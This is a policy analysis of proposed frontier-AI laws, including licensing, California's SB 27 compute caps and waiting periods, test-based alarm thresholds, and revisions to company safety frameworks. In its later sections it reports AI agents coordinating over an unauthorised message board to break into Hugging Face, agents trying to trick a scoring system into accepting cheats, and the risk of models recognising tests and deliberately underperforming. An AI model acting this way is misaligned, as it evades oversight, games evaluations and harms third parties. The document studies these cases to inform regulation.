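| Could the government stop Larkfield's model? | Probably | Yes | Yes after 18 months, doubtful before | Probably not |

Anthropic's answer has some merit. The testers estimate a 98% chance that blocking the model for a year would prevent no disaster of that size, while its customers would certainly lose a useful product. But the government needn't block it for a year. Larkfield could spend six weeks repairing the filter and apply again, so caution would do much less harm.

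Requiring an imminent risk also delays action too long, because evidence that a particular group is about to use a model for an attack will usually turn up after the group has the model. If Larkfield had published the weights, a court order by then would achieve very little.

### The case against licensing

A 2023 Senate framework released by Senator Richard Blumenthal's office would have required companies developing models such as GPT-4 to get a license from an independent body, test models before release and report incidents. In 2025 Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley proposed mandatory testing by the Department of Energy before any model above a computing threshold could go on the market, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. The federal government then turned against regulation for a time and actively opposed state laws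 on frontier AI, according to CSIS.

The 2023 proposal also shows how a licensing rule can become outdated. GPT-4 was the leading model then, but today anyone can download a better one, so a requirement tied to GPT-4's level of ability would now cover many companies.

Cost is the most common objection. *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* (Londono, 2026), written for the libertarian Cato Institute, accepts that a federal framework could help consumers and industry, but only if it replaces state rules, because a patchwork is costly and confusing. None of the three bills would override stronger state laws, so Larkfield could pay for a federal licence and still have to comply with California's law. The trade group NetChoice told the Washington Examiner that audits and data sharing could also expose trade secrets.

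The cost of compliance is a minor problem for the companies. If Larkfield had to spend $20 million a year, that would be 1% of its revenue. Leaks of trade secrets are a more serious worry, because evaluators with deep access to several rival companies would be an obvious target for spies. Strict security rules for the evaluators would reduce this risk, and so would letting them examine models on the developer's own computers.

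Delay could cost developers far more. Suppose an agency can test three models at once and each test takes a month, so it can test 36 models a year. If developers submit 45, nine will be waiting at the end of the first year, and the next applicant will wait three months for its test to begin. A model can lose its market lead in that time, so the wait would penalize its developer heavily for reasons unrelated to safety. The Institute for Security and Technology similarly argues that CAISSI would need enough staff and tools to keep up with every release before a testing requirement had real force.

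Congress could give the agency a deadline, after which the company may go ahead without a decision. But an understaffed agency would then approve models by default, including dangerous ones. Funding enough testers is the better solution, and it should be affordable because there are only about five leading laboratories. Minor updates could also get a shorter check.

Another objection is that licences protect large companies from competition, since large companies can afford lawyers and testers that a new firm can't. FRONTIER's sponsors addressed this in July. In a statement from the Office of Rep. Obernolte, Representative Scott Franklin said that the bill covered only "the handful of companies" building the most powerful models, and tied coverage to research spending so that startups would be exempt. The spending test works well for a firm of 20 people but helps less once a firm has grown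 large enough to challenge the leaders, because the rules would then apply to it.

Political misuse is the hardest objection to answer. An official who disliked Larkfield's owners could delay its application indefinitely without having to give a reason. The export controls on Anthropic's models show why companies take this risk seriously.

But those controls came without a licensing law. Hashim and colleagues describe MONITOR as in effect formalising what the Trump administration already does, so rejecting the bill wouldn't necessarily free companies from official control. A statute could restrain officials by making them publish their standards, decide by a deadline, give written reasons and defend a refusal in court, without making them wait until a disaster was imminent. Anthropic is right to want a judge involved, but the judge could review the decision after the government had paused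 the release. For example, the Commerce Department might be able to block a model for 30 days and need a court order to extend the block.

The Senate bill under negotiation in September came close to this. Stan reported on 14 September that the bill would have let a company challenge a blocking decision in federal court. The negotiators, John Thune, Ted Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, had not published a text and were still discussing how much power the government should have. Senator Maria Cantwell, whose own framework for frontier AI was public by early October, wanted the government to play a larger role in reviewing models.

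The next Congress begins on 3 January 2027, as Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) notes, and bills that haven't passed by then lapse. Sponsors will have to reintroduce all of these texts in a Congress that Democrats will control.

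## Should requirements limit the speed of AI development?

Testing a model and building safeguards for it take time, and AI is speeding up the research that produces the next model. If that research gets much faster, safety work could fall behind even at companies that obey every rule on testing and reporting. In late 2026 several lawmakers and the head of Anthropic proposed limits on the speed of development itself. The most detailed of these proposals is SB 27, a bill that Senator Josh Becker introduced in California on 7 December 2026. The legislature has not yet considered it.

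### Why safeguards might not keep up

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing the research that produces more capable AI systems, with little or no human work. Each new model would speed up work on its successor, so the time between models could keep shrinking.

Suppose Larkfield, the imaginary developer, needs three months to find out whether a model helps novices grow a virus, because volunteers have to do the laboratory work by hand. If Larkfield builds a new model every six months, it gets the answer while the tested model is still its most capable. If AI researchers cut the gap to two months, it gets the answer after it has moved on to a more capable model. AI can also speed up some safety work, such as writing tests and searching for flaws, but trials with volunteers, outside reviews and new laws still depend on people.

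A rule that made Larkfield finish its tests before using each model would automatically slow it down. But no existing test can reliably show that a model is safe, so supporters of a speed limit want time to improve the tests and safeguards as well as to run the tests.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gave two reasons for slowing down. First, he wrote that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about the summer, mainly because AI was helping to build the next generation. The evaluator METR has since tried to measure this acceleration at Anthropic. His second reason was that OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face. Amodei worries that within 6 to 12 months, a similarly misaligned but more capable group of agents could take over computers across the internet and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

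Slowing AI development improves safety only if researchers can use the extra time. Amodei thinks that calls for a pause in 2023 made little sense because the models of the time were too weak to deceive anyone or carry out cyberattacks, which left researchers little to study. Today's models can do both, and Amodei believes that another year or two of research on them could greatly reduce the risk. But slowing down could also delay medical cures. Amodei's father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and Amodei expects AI to cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. If that is right, many people could die because of a year's delay, so the case for a speed limit depends on how much that year would reduce the risk from AI.

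### A cap on research computing

From 1 April 2027, SB 27 would limit the share of a very large developer's computing power that could go to frontier AI research and development, which includes training models, running experiments and running AI agents that do research. The bill leaves the percentage blank.

Suppose Larkfield has 100,000 identical chips and uses 60,000 for research, 30,000 to serve customers and 10,000 for safety work. A hypothetical rule limiting research to 40% of its chips would leave it 40,000 for research, a third less than before. Its research would probably slow by less than a third, because it would drop the least promising experiments first.

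The cap limits only the share of chips used for research, so Larkfield could get back to 60,000 research chips by expanding to 150,000 in total and using the other 90,000 for customers and safety. If it grew that much in six months, it would reach that level by October. It would still have a third fewer research chips than if it had kept the research share at 60%, but a fixed percentage lets research compute grow with the total.

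A cap on the share of compute used for research also affects companies unevenly. A company with few customers that used 90% of its chips for research would lose more than half of its research compute, while one already below 40% would lose nothing. This could protect established companies from a well-funded challenger. Mowshowitz, who endorses the bill, reports that an OpenAI employee known as Roon supports other parts of it but worries about caps of this kind.

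### A wait before a new model can do research

SB 27's other limit is a waiting period, which would also take effect on 1 April 2027. Its length, too, is left blank. Each period would run from the developer's last change to a model's weights. According to Lifland and colleagues, the developer could meanwhile train the model, evaluate it, sell access to it and use it for safety and security work. It couldn't use the model internally to automate frontier research, or use the model's output to materially improve the design or training of frontier models. Safety researchers could therefore use a new model in their work before the people building its successor could.

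Engineers could continue their research with an older model during the wait. Suppose Larkfield's old model makes its research twice as fast as it would be without AI, and the new one makes it three times as fast. During a 90-day wait, Larkfield would do 180 days' worth of unaided research with the old model. It could have done the same work in 60 days with the new model, so the wait would delay its research by 30 days. If the new model made research ten times as fast, the delay would be 72 days.

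A waiting period therefore has the most effect when models are improving quickly. Lifland and colleagues want both limits because the cap would slow research immediately, and the waiting period would restrain a later surge, after AI had taken over the research.

Starting the waiting period at the last change to the weights could delay the use of repaired models. Suppose Larkfield finishes a model on 1 June and the wait is 60 days. It can use the model for research from 31 July. If it retrains the model on 15 July to fix a safety flaw, it can't use the repaired version until 13 September, but it can presumably still use the flawed version from 31 July. The legislature could exempt safety repairs, but it would then have to prevent companies from calling every improvement a repair.

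### Reports and powers to change the limits

Very large developers would also have to publish monthly reports on how they divide their computing power between research, serving customers and reducing risk, according to Newsweek. Lifland and colleagues add that the reports would cover what the models can do and the results of employee surveys, including staff estimates of how much AI speeds up their work. Surveys could reveal an acceleration that chip counts miss, although staff may misjudge how much AI helps them.

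From July 2027, the California Office of Emergency Services could limit the pace of AI development in other ways, or make developers devote a minimum share of their computing to safety. Mowshowitz thinks these powers could include absolute limits on model capabilities. Data Governance Signal's *California senator introduces Keeping Human Control of AI Act* says the office would first have to make findings and consider less burdensome options. The legislature could therefore start with cautious numbers and let the office tighten them as evidence arrived. But an emergency agency would need a lot of new expertise to judge how fast AI research should go.

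### Amodei's speed limit

A week before SB 27 appeared, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) proposed five principles for legislation, including a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. A developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future models, and an agency could lengthen the wait substantially. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block training or use of models that reach certain levels of ability without matching improvements in safety.

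Anthropic has adopted a 14-day wait for itself as an experiment. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) considers this far too short. Häggström had compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's proposal to slowing to 50. After reading about the 14 days, Häggström changed the 50 to 85. Even if six more generations of models followed the start of recursive self-improvement, waiting 14 days for each would add up to only 84 days.

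Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, used a forecasting model to estimate the effect of these waits. Starting in January 2027, a 60- to 90-day wait for every improved model would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. The 14-day wait would delay the first milestone by about two weeks and the second by about four.

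Anthropic also postponed the main training run for its next model by six weeks, but continued its other research. Lifland's model estimates that this delayed dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, which Lifland thinks is slightly too low. All of these figures are medians from very wide ranges, and they depend on assumptions about how much AI contributes to research. Still, they suggest that the delay depends less on the length of a pause than on the research that continues during it.

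In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. Anthropic was ahead of its rivals and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei called for everyone to slow down. A company in the lead has an interest in a rule that makes it harder to catch up. That doesn't make Amodei's argument wrong, but it is a good reason for a public body to choose the numbers in any such rule.

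In Senator Scott Wiener's *Lawmakers Behind State AI Safety Laws Call For Industry-Wide AI Safety Pact*, the legislators behind the California, New York and Illinois laws propose something between self-regulation and a legal limit. They ask companies to agree on a pace, with independent verification, until safety research catches up. Companies could start without waiting for a legislature, but any of them could refuse to join or later withdraw. Amodei also warns that some useful coordination between companies is legally difficult and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals. A statute such as SB 27 avoids this problem by giving every covered company the same duty.

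### Limits on growth, and an outright moratorium

A broader clause in the SAFE AI Act, the discussion draft published in Congress on 2 December 2026, would allow the federal testing centre CAISSI to set limits on growth in models' capabilities or in the inputs used to build them, such as computing power.

Inputs such as training compute are easier to measure than capabilities, but a limit on inputs becomes less strict as algorithms improve. Suppose a developer could only double its training compute each year, while better algorithms halved the compute needed for a given level of capability over the same period. The developer's effective training compute would then grow fourfold each year. A limit on capabilities would account for better algorithms, but somebody would have to decide how to measure capabilities. A developer also might not discover that a model was over the limit until after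 training it.

Another California bill, SB 11, would impose an outright moratorium, according to Mowshowitz. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) is probably referring to this bill when it describes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI. A moratorium would not require choosing a percentage or a number of days. Lifland also favours pausing AI research as soon as possible, while the US tries to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, because AI has great benefits and authoritarian states might build it first.

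### What counts as self-improvement?

In *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation*, Lorica (2026) doubts that a ban on recursive self-improvement would mean much without a clear definition. Lorica asks whether it would cover a coding agent that improves one part of a training system, or one that runs a series of experiments and chooses the best result. Amodei describes self-improvement as a spectrum. At one end, companies have for years used AI to make calculations on their chips more efficient and to write code for filtering data. At the other, a model would build its successor with no human involvement or understanding, and the successor would do the same.

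Deciding which research to ban is a serious problem for a moratorium. A broad definition would ban ordinary programming tools. A narrow one that covers only research without any human involvement might let a company continue by having an employee approve each step without reading it.

SB 27 partly avoids the problem by limiting all frontier research, whoever or whatever does it. But the waiting period still depends on which uses of a model "automate" research or "materially" improve frontier models. If Larkfield's new model made its training software 20% faster, that would clearly break the rule. It is less clear whether the rule would be broken if the model summarised published papers for a researcher who then had a good idea. Lifland and colleagues think the bill's wording is good but concede that it is somewhat vague and may need to be more specific to be enforceable.

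Regulators can treat some kinds of self-improvement differently from others. Newsweek reports that Microsoft has called for graduated safeguards on autonomous AI research. AB 1, the companion bill to SB 27, would require developers to assess self-improvement as a severe risk. A graduated rule could allow a new model to fix bugs immediately, make it wait before running experiments, and require an outside review before it designed its successor. Officials would still have to decide which activities fall under each restriction, but a single mistake would matter less than it would under a ban.

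Lorica also questions proposals to make companies release a model to the public for three to nine months before using it in their own research. Public use may not show what a model would do with access to a laboratory's research tools and training systems. SB 27 doesn't require public release during its wait, but the wait would end after a set time. Lorica considers short delays to complete safety testing a reasonable compromise. The wait would be more useful if its end depended on the test results.

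### Ways round the limits

Lifland and colleagues support SB 27 but also give the most detailed account of its weaknesses. They object most strongly to its exemption for models trained with less than 10^25 FLOPs, but some of the other problems would remain if the exemption were removed.

The bill counts computing operations and lets each developer choose how to measure them. A company with several kinds of chip could exploit this. Suppose Larkfield now has 50,000 new chips, which it counts as four units each, and 50,000 old ones, which it counts as one. A new chip is only twice as useful for research as an old one. The total is 250,000 units, so a 40% cap allows 100,000 for research. Larkfield assigns all its old chips and 12,500 new ones to research, and reports exactly 40%. Measured by usefulness, those chips make up half of its computing power. The state could make this harder by publishing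 a standard rating for each type of chip.

A developer could also move research to a startup, since startups wouldn't have to wait. If Larkfield sold a startup access to its newest model, it would be serving a customer, so the startup's research wouldn't count towards Larkfield's cap. Larkfield could later hire the startup's staff or buy its results. The ban on using a new model's output to improve frontier models might cover some of these deals during the waiting period, but the state would struggle to trace an idea back to the model that produced it. The state could prevent much of this by counting computing sold for frontier research towards the seller's cap, though Larkfield would then have to know what its customers were doing.

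The bill would not require independent checks of the companies' reports until 1 October 2028, 18 months after the cap begins. Until then the regulator would have no power to audit the reports, so California would depend on figures from companies with a strong reason to understate their research.

The penalties may not be enough to discourage cheating either. The attorney general could seek court orders and fines of up to $1 million a day for each violation, or a percentage of worldwide annual revenue if that is higher. That percentage has also been left blank. At $1 million a day, ignoring a 90-day wait would cost $90 million. That is 4.5% of annual revenue for Larkfield, which takes in $2 billion, but less than 0.1% for a company that takes in $100 billion. A company that expected a 90-day lead to be worth billions might ignore the wait and pay the fine.

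### Rivals, and the time available

One objection to limits is that they slow the companies that obey them but not their rivals. Critics of such bills often also say that the bills protect the leading laboratories. Mowshowitz replies that SB 27 would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage, since only the largest developers face its limits. That answers the charge of favouritism but strengthens the objection about rivals, because a Chinese developer that did no business in California could continue at full speed.

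Amodei proposes slowing down while keeping export controls on China and seeking cooperation on safety. Lifland thinks that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, far longer than the US lead over China, and so would probably need an international agreement. If negotiations failed, Lifland would favor resuming development as slowly as possible without losing to China. On either view, a state or national limit can use up some of the US lead but can't safely outlast it. Because the length of that lead depends on estimates of Chinese progress, a fixed limit is hard to write into law.

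Lifland and colleagues, who support SB 27, say that it might gain a year or so, "quite optimistically", for safety research and for negotiating broader limits. They also worry that the bill will come too late. One forecaster they work with gives May 2027 as the median date for an AI that could fully automate AI research, and their own medians are later that year. Those forecasts may well prove too early, but if the May date is right, the cap would begin only a month or so before such an AI arrives, and the Office of Emergency Services would gain its powers afterwards.

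Even an April start would be very fast for a legislature whose session begins in earnest on 4 January. Mowshowitz would not have endorsed a bill like this a year earlier because he feared the state would implement it badly or too aggressively. He now considers that risk worth taking. Legislators who are less sure how soon AI will automate its own research could start with the reports and a short waiting period, and introduce the independent checks earlier. That would give them some evidence of how fast the research is moving before they decide how much of it to stop.

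## What should trigger a revision?

Any limits in California's SB 27 could soon be wrong if AI research sped up or slowed down. Capability thresholds and required safeguards go out of date too. A law can require officials to reopen a rule on a fixed date, after a test result or an incident, or when a forecast suggests it will soon be too weak.

### Fixed dates

A review every two years is simple to write into law, and nobody can argue about whether it is due. It also makes officials look at rules that have become too strict. Bad test results and accidents lead to calls for tighter rules, but no similar event draws attention to a rule that covers companies it no longer needs to cover.

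A fixed date is a weak trigger for revision because the pace of AI progress changes. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, measures a model's cyber ability by how long a human expert would need to do the tasks it can complete on its own. In February 2026, AISI estimated that this task length had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, according to Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections*. At that rate, task length would grow nearly sixfold in a year and 34-fold in two.

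Anthropic can revise its own safety framework at any time, and it hasn't followed a fixed schedule. The second main version came 13 months after the first, and the third came 16 months after that, in February 2026. By 8 July, Anthropic was using *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). A fixed date is more useful as a backstop, for when nothing else has prompted officials to reopen a rule.

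### Test results

On 1 December 2026, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had broken into AISI's hardest simulated company network in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. The older GPT-5.6 Sol always failed. AISI had spent five months building the network, called Zero Energy, and had deliberately left no way in. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, wrote that "we expected this range to hold for a lot longer".

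The models worked without human help, but the conditions favoured them. AISI switched off their cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more access at the start than AISI intended. The result is therefore closer to a measure of the danger if someone steals the weights or gets past the safeguards, and it doesn't show what an ordinary customer could do with either model.

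In April, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* had described the first model to complete an easier test, a 32-step attack on a small, weakly defended network. AISI estimates that the attack would take human experts 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. A later version succeeded in 6 of 10, according to Yellow's *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. AISI changed both the network and the models between April and December, so the results can't be used to calculate a growth rate. Still, in about eight months the best result went from occasional success against a weak network to consistent success against a much stronger one.

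Whether a test result triggers anything can depend on small choices of wording. Suppose a law in April had required stronger safeguards for any model that completed more than half of the 32 steps on average. Mythos Preview averaged 22, so the law would have applied. It wouldn't have applied if the threshold had been completing the whole attack in more than half of attempts. Ten attempts are also too few to measure a success rate precisely. A model that succeeds in three of ten could have a true success rate anywhere from about 7% to 65%.

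Whether a model triggers a revision also depends on the test used. The security company Irregular tested GPT-6 Astra on real software and hardware. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports a 39% success rate on "Hard" challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Neither model solved any "Elite" challenges, so a rule tied to that level would not have applied to a model that beat AISI's hardest network every time. Astra did worse on "Medium" challenges, at 30%, than on Hard ones, so the labels are only a rough guide to difficulty.

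A test network also becomes less useful once a model succeeds in every run, because it can't show whether the next model is better. AISI took five months to build Zero Energy, slightly longer than its estimate of how long cyber ability takes to double. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI believes hacking skill increasingly emerges as a by-product of better programming and autonomy, so regulators also can't rely on a developer's intentions to decide which tests to run.

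OpenAI's handling of Astra shows how to act on an imperfect test. In August, OpenAI announced that preliminary results meant it couldn't rule out that the model had reached its "Critical" level of cyber ability, which includes carrying out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets without human help. It strengthened Astra's safeguards without waiting for proof. In OpenAI's own tests of attempts to get round safeguards, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol, according to *Path to Astra*. AISI published its results, which support the Critical rating, at least three months after OpenAI's announcement.

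### How far below the danger line to put the alarm

A 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* let the company release a model whose abilities were "sufficiently far away" from the policy's thresholds. The distance needed depends on how fast those abilities grow and how often somebody tests them.

A model that scores just below the alarm level today may be over the danger line before the next test. If the ability grows by a factor g each month and tests come every k months, it grows by g^k between tests. The alarm has to sit that far below the line:

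alarm level = danger line / g^k

Suppose a regulator tests the models of Larkfield, the imaginary developer, every six months and considers a model dangerous once it can carry out attacks that would take an expert 40 hours. With a doubling time of 4.7 months, g is 2^(1/4.7), or about 1.16, and g^6 is about 2.42. The regulator should set the alarm at 40/2.42, or about 16.5 hours. If Larkfield then needs three months to install stronger safeguards, the exponent rises from six to nine, and the alarm level falls to 10.6 hours.

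The next table gives the alarm level, in hours, for the same 40-hour line. Its 3.5-month row uses a figure from *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about measurements that the evaluator METR made on a different set of tasks. METR first estimated a doubling time of seven months, but models released in 2024 and 2025 improved about twice as fast.

| Ability doubles every | Tests every 3 months | Tests every 6 months | Tests every 12 months |
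|---|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 30.8 | 23.8 | 14.1 |
| 4.7 months | 25.7 | 16.5 | 6.8 |
| 3.5 months | 22.1 | 12.2 | 3.7 |

*The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, a newsletter post by foxphilip, advises policymakers to watch the slope of the curve more than the latest point on it. But the slope is hard to know. In November 2025, AISI put the doubling time for cyber ability at eight months. A regulator who trusted that figure would have set the six-month alarm at about 24 hours and passed a model that scored 23 hours. If ability was in fact doubling every 4.7 months, Larkfield's models would have crossed the 40-hour line in less than four months, more than two months before the next test.

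Progress also comes in jumps. *Over eight months of progress in two*, another forum post, estimates that the length of task Anthropic's best model could complete half the time rose from about 12 hours to 87 in the two months between Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. The estimate is a rough conversion from other test scores. If it is right, task length grew more than sevenfold, when a regulator assuming a doubling time of 3.5 months would have expected it to grow about 1.5-fold. If the line had been 40 hours, that regulator would have set the alarm at 27 hours. Opus 4.6 would have been well below the alarm, and Mythos Preview would have been at more than twice the line.

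No reasonable margin covers a jump of that size, so regulators also need a test for each new model before anyone uses it, regardless of the review schedule.

### False alarms and missed alarms

A wide margin catches more dangerous models but also more harmless ones. Suppose 10 of every 100 new models are dangerous. At a high alarm level, a test flags 9 dangerous models and 9 harmless ones, so it misses one dangerous model and half of its alarms are false. At a lower level, which gives a wider margin, it flags all 10 dangerous models but also 27 harmless ones, so nearly three-quarters of its alarms are false.

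If an alarm means two weeks of extra testing, the lower level is clearly better, because it lets no dangerous model through and only delays 18 more harmless ones by two weeks. But companies will contest every alarm if it leads to a ban, and the regulator will come under pressure to raise the level. An early alarm should therefore have mild consequences, such as extra testing, and heavier ones should be reserved for results near the danger line.

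Some false alarms occur because simulations differ from reality. *When AI Leaves the Lab* (2026), from the UK's technology department (DSIT) and cyber security centre (NCSC), warns that a high benchmark score "does not necessarily translate" into finding and fixing real flaws. Tests can also underestimate a model. In April, AISI limited how much text a model could process in each attempt, and Mythos Preview was still improving when it reached the limit, so an attacker with more money might get more out of the same model.

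Models can also recognise when they are being tested. PulseAugur's *METR finds Anthropic's Claude Opus sabotage risk low but urges deeper analysis* reports that METR, in reviewing Anthropic's safety report on Claude Opus 4.6, was concerned that this awareness could weaken the evidence about a model's behaviour and that some misbehaviour might have gone undetected.

Models may go to great lengths to influence a test result. In July 2026, a large group of OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking ability spent days trying to trick the scoring system into accepting cheats, according to Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Such cheating inflates the score and causes a false alarm. It would be more dangerous if a model recognised a test and deliberately did badly, because the test would then fail to detect a dangerous ability.

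When METR evaluated GPT-5 in 2025, it had an AI system review the model's written reasoning for signs of deliberate underperformance, and asked OpenAI to complete a checklist about whether the results could be misleading. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) concludes that such underperformance was unlikely, but that the approach would need considerable work as models improved. The approach relies on the model writing down what it is really doing and on the company answering truthfully. If testers thought a model might be hiding half its ability, they would have to halve the alarm level again, from 16.5 hours to about 8.

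### Incidents

An incident provides real-world evidence, which legislators find much harder to ignore than a test score. But it comes after something has gone wrong, so a policy of revising requirements only after a serious incident will have failed if the first one is an epidemic.

From 7 to 13 July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that were running separately during a test used an unauthorised message board, and some of them coordinated an attack over several days and broke into Hugging Face. They exchanged more than 70,000 messages, according to Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026). Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't know at the time that its agents were attacking Hugging Face. A requirement to report incidents within two or fifteen days doesn't help while the company hasn't noticed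 the incident.

Several later steps explicitly responded to the attack. OpenAI described it at a security conference on 5 August and published a 37-page technical report on 26 August. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published an outside investigation the same day. Amodei cited the attack in September as a reason to slow down, and in October the European Commission disclosed that it had asked OpenAI for information about it.

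Other steps came after the attack, but it isn't clear that the attack caused them. The Commission made its first general requests to developers on 24 August, but the AI Act had already set the date when the Commission's enforcement powers would begin. OpenAI's August announcement about Astra is based on test results and mentions Hugging Face only to say that Astra wasn't involved. The Senate's draft bill followed in September, and the companies pledged to hire auditors in December.

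What officials learn from an incident depends on who investigates it. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, from METR and the research group Redwood Research, worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, and OpenAI asked them to look only at the week from 7 to 13 July. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* lists METR's much broader requirements for a thorough investigation, which include running the models involved, reading complete records of what they did, interviewing staff and searching the training data. A commenter on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation* argued that the law should require companies to accept an investigation of any incident above a set severity, with the access and independence that US investigators have after a plane crash.

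That level should be low enough to include near misses. A threshold of 50 deaths, like SB 53's, would have excluded the Hugging Face incident. Officials also have to avoid writing a rule that fits only the last accident. Better isolation of test environments is an obvious response to the July attack, but it wouldn't stop a model from helping a customer grow a virus. Researchers also told Axios that security controls alone wouldn't prevent similar incidents as agents became more capable.

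### Forecasts

A forecast lets officials act before a danger exists, but outsiders may be unable to check it. In November 2026 METR published the most detailed outside study so far of how much AI is speeding up AI research at a developer. METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They interviewed about fifteen employees and examined internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment except free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

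METR concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it wouldn't have been surprised by 1.3 or 3 times as fast. The estimate draws on Anthropic's own index of test scores, which was growing at 1.9 times the earlier rate (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). When METR included other developers' models, the figure fell to 1.4. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration. Progress on less well-specified tasks may be slower. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a clear speed-up on several measures but cautioned that it may not extend to tasks whose results are hard to check.

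Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public, and METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the details could help other developers go faster. That concern is reasonable when the danger is a race, but the public can't check the removed evidence and has to rely on METR's judgement. Anthropic also dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing power between safety and making models more capable.

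The findings mattered because Anthropic's framework has a threshold for AI that doubles the pace of progress. The original wording could have meant doubling the growth of AI's abilities or doubling the productivity of researchers, so Anthropic clarified it in version 3.1. The speed-up was still hard to measure. In its public risk report in August, Anthropic put it at "not yet" a factor of 2. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, recounts that Anthropic called it plausible in the private version that it had passed 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is much smaller than the uncertainty in either figure.

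METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the threshold. In May, METR (2026) had judged that an earlier Anthropic report didn't adequately support its conclusion on the same subject, partly because the report relied on a survey that had poorly framed questions and included too few staff.

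On 10 November, five days after METR's assessment, Anthropic announced in a filing for its planned share sale that it had met the threshold. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic based this on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, rather than on what it had observed from current models. The day before the filing, Anthropic had published a safety report on its newest model, Claude Mythos 5.2, in which it said the model probably hadn't met the threshold. Zinner points out that both statements can be true, since the safety report concerns a single model and the filing concerns the direction of the company's research. METR's report may have influenced the decision, but Anthropic had already warned in an earlier version of the filing that it might "imminently" meet the threshold.

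Acting on expected progress is sensible when safeguards take months to prepare. But the company decides when its expectations are strong enough to act on. Even the forecasts of experts with no product to sell can be far off. Greenblatt, for example, had expected AI to speed up research by only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

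Regulators could respond to an uncertain forecast by testing more often. If progress becomes twice as fast, a measured ability grows by a factor of g^2 each month instead of g, and regulators can keep the same alarm level by halving the time between tests. Larkfield would face a test every three months instead of every six. If the forecast was wrong, Larkfield would have spent some money on unnecessary tests, which is much easier to correct than a ban based on evidence that nobody outside the company can read.

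## How have companies revised their own safety frameworks?

In November 2026, Anthropic declared that its threshold for automated AI research had been met. That threshold comes from a safety framework the company had revised eight times since 2023. A company can rewrite its framework in weeks without anyone's permission, so these documents are a good record of what happens to safety requirements that are easy to change. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all revised their frameworks to add tests and reports, and to make some of their promises depend on what competitors do.

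### Anthropic's policy up to 2025

Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modeled on the biosafety levels that require laboratories to take stricter precautions with more dangerous germs. Each ASL had its own list of safeguards, and Anthropic promised to pause training if its models became too dangerous for the safeguards it had.

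The policy also required Anthropic to test a model after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that accounts for both computing power and better algorithms, and at least every three months. Anthropic would set the warning threshold at a sixth of the effective compute at which it expected the model to become dangerous. If a model was just below the threshold, a fourfold increase before the next test would bring it to only two-thirds of the dangerous level.

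In October 2024 Anthropic admitted four lapses. It had finished a round of tests three days late and had replaced some of the tasks named in the policy. Some tests left out basic techniques for improving a model's performance, such as letting it reason step by step. In one area, it had not designed its tests to show the sixfold margin. Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk.

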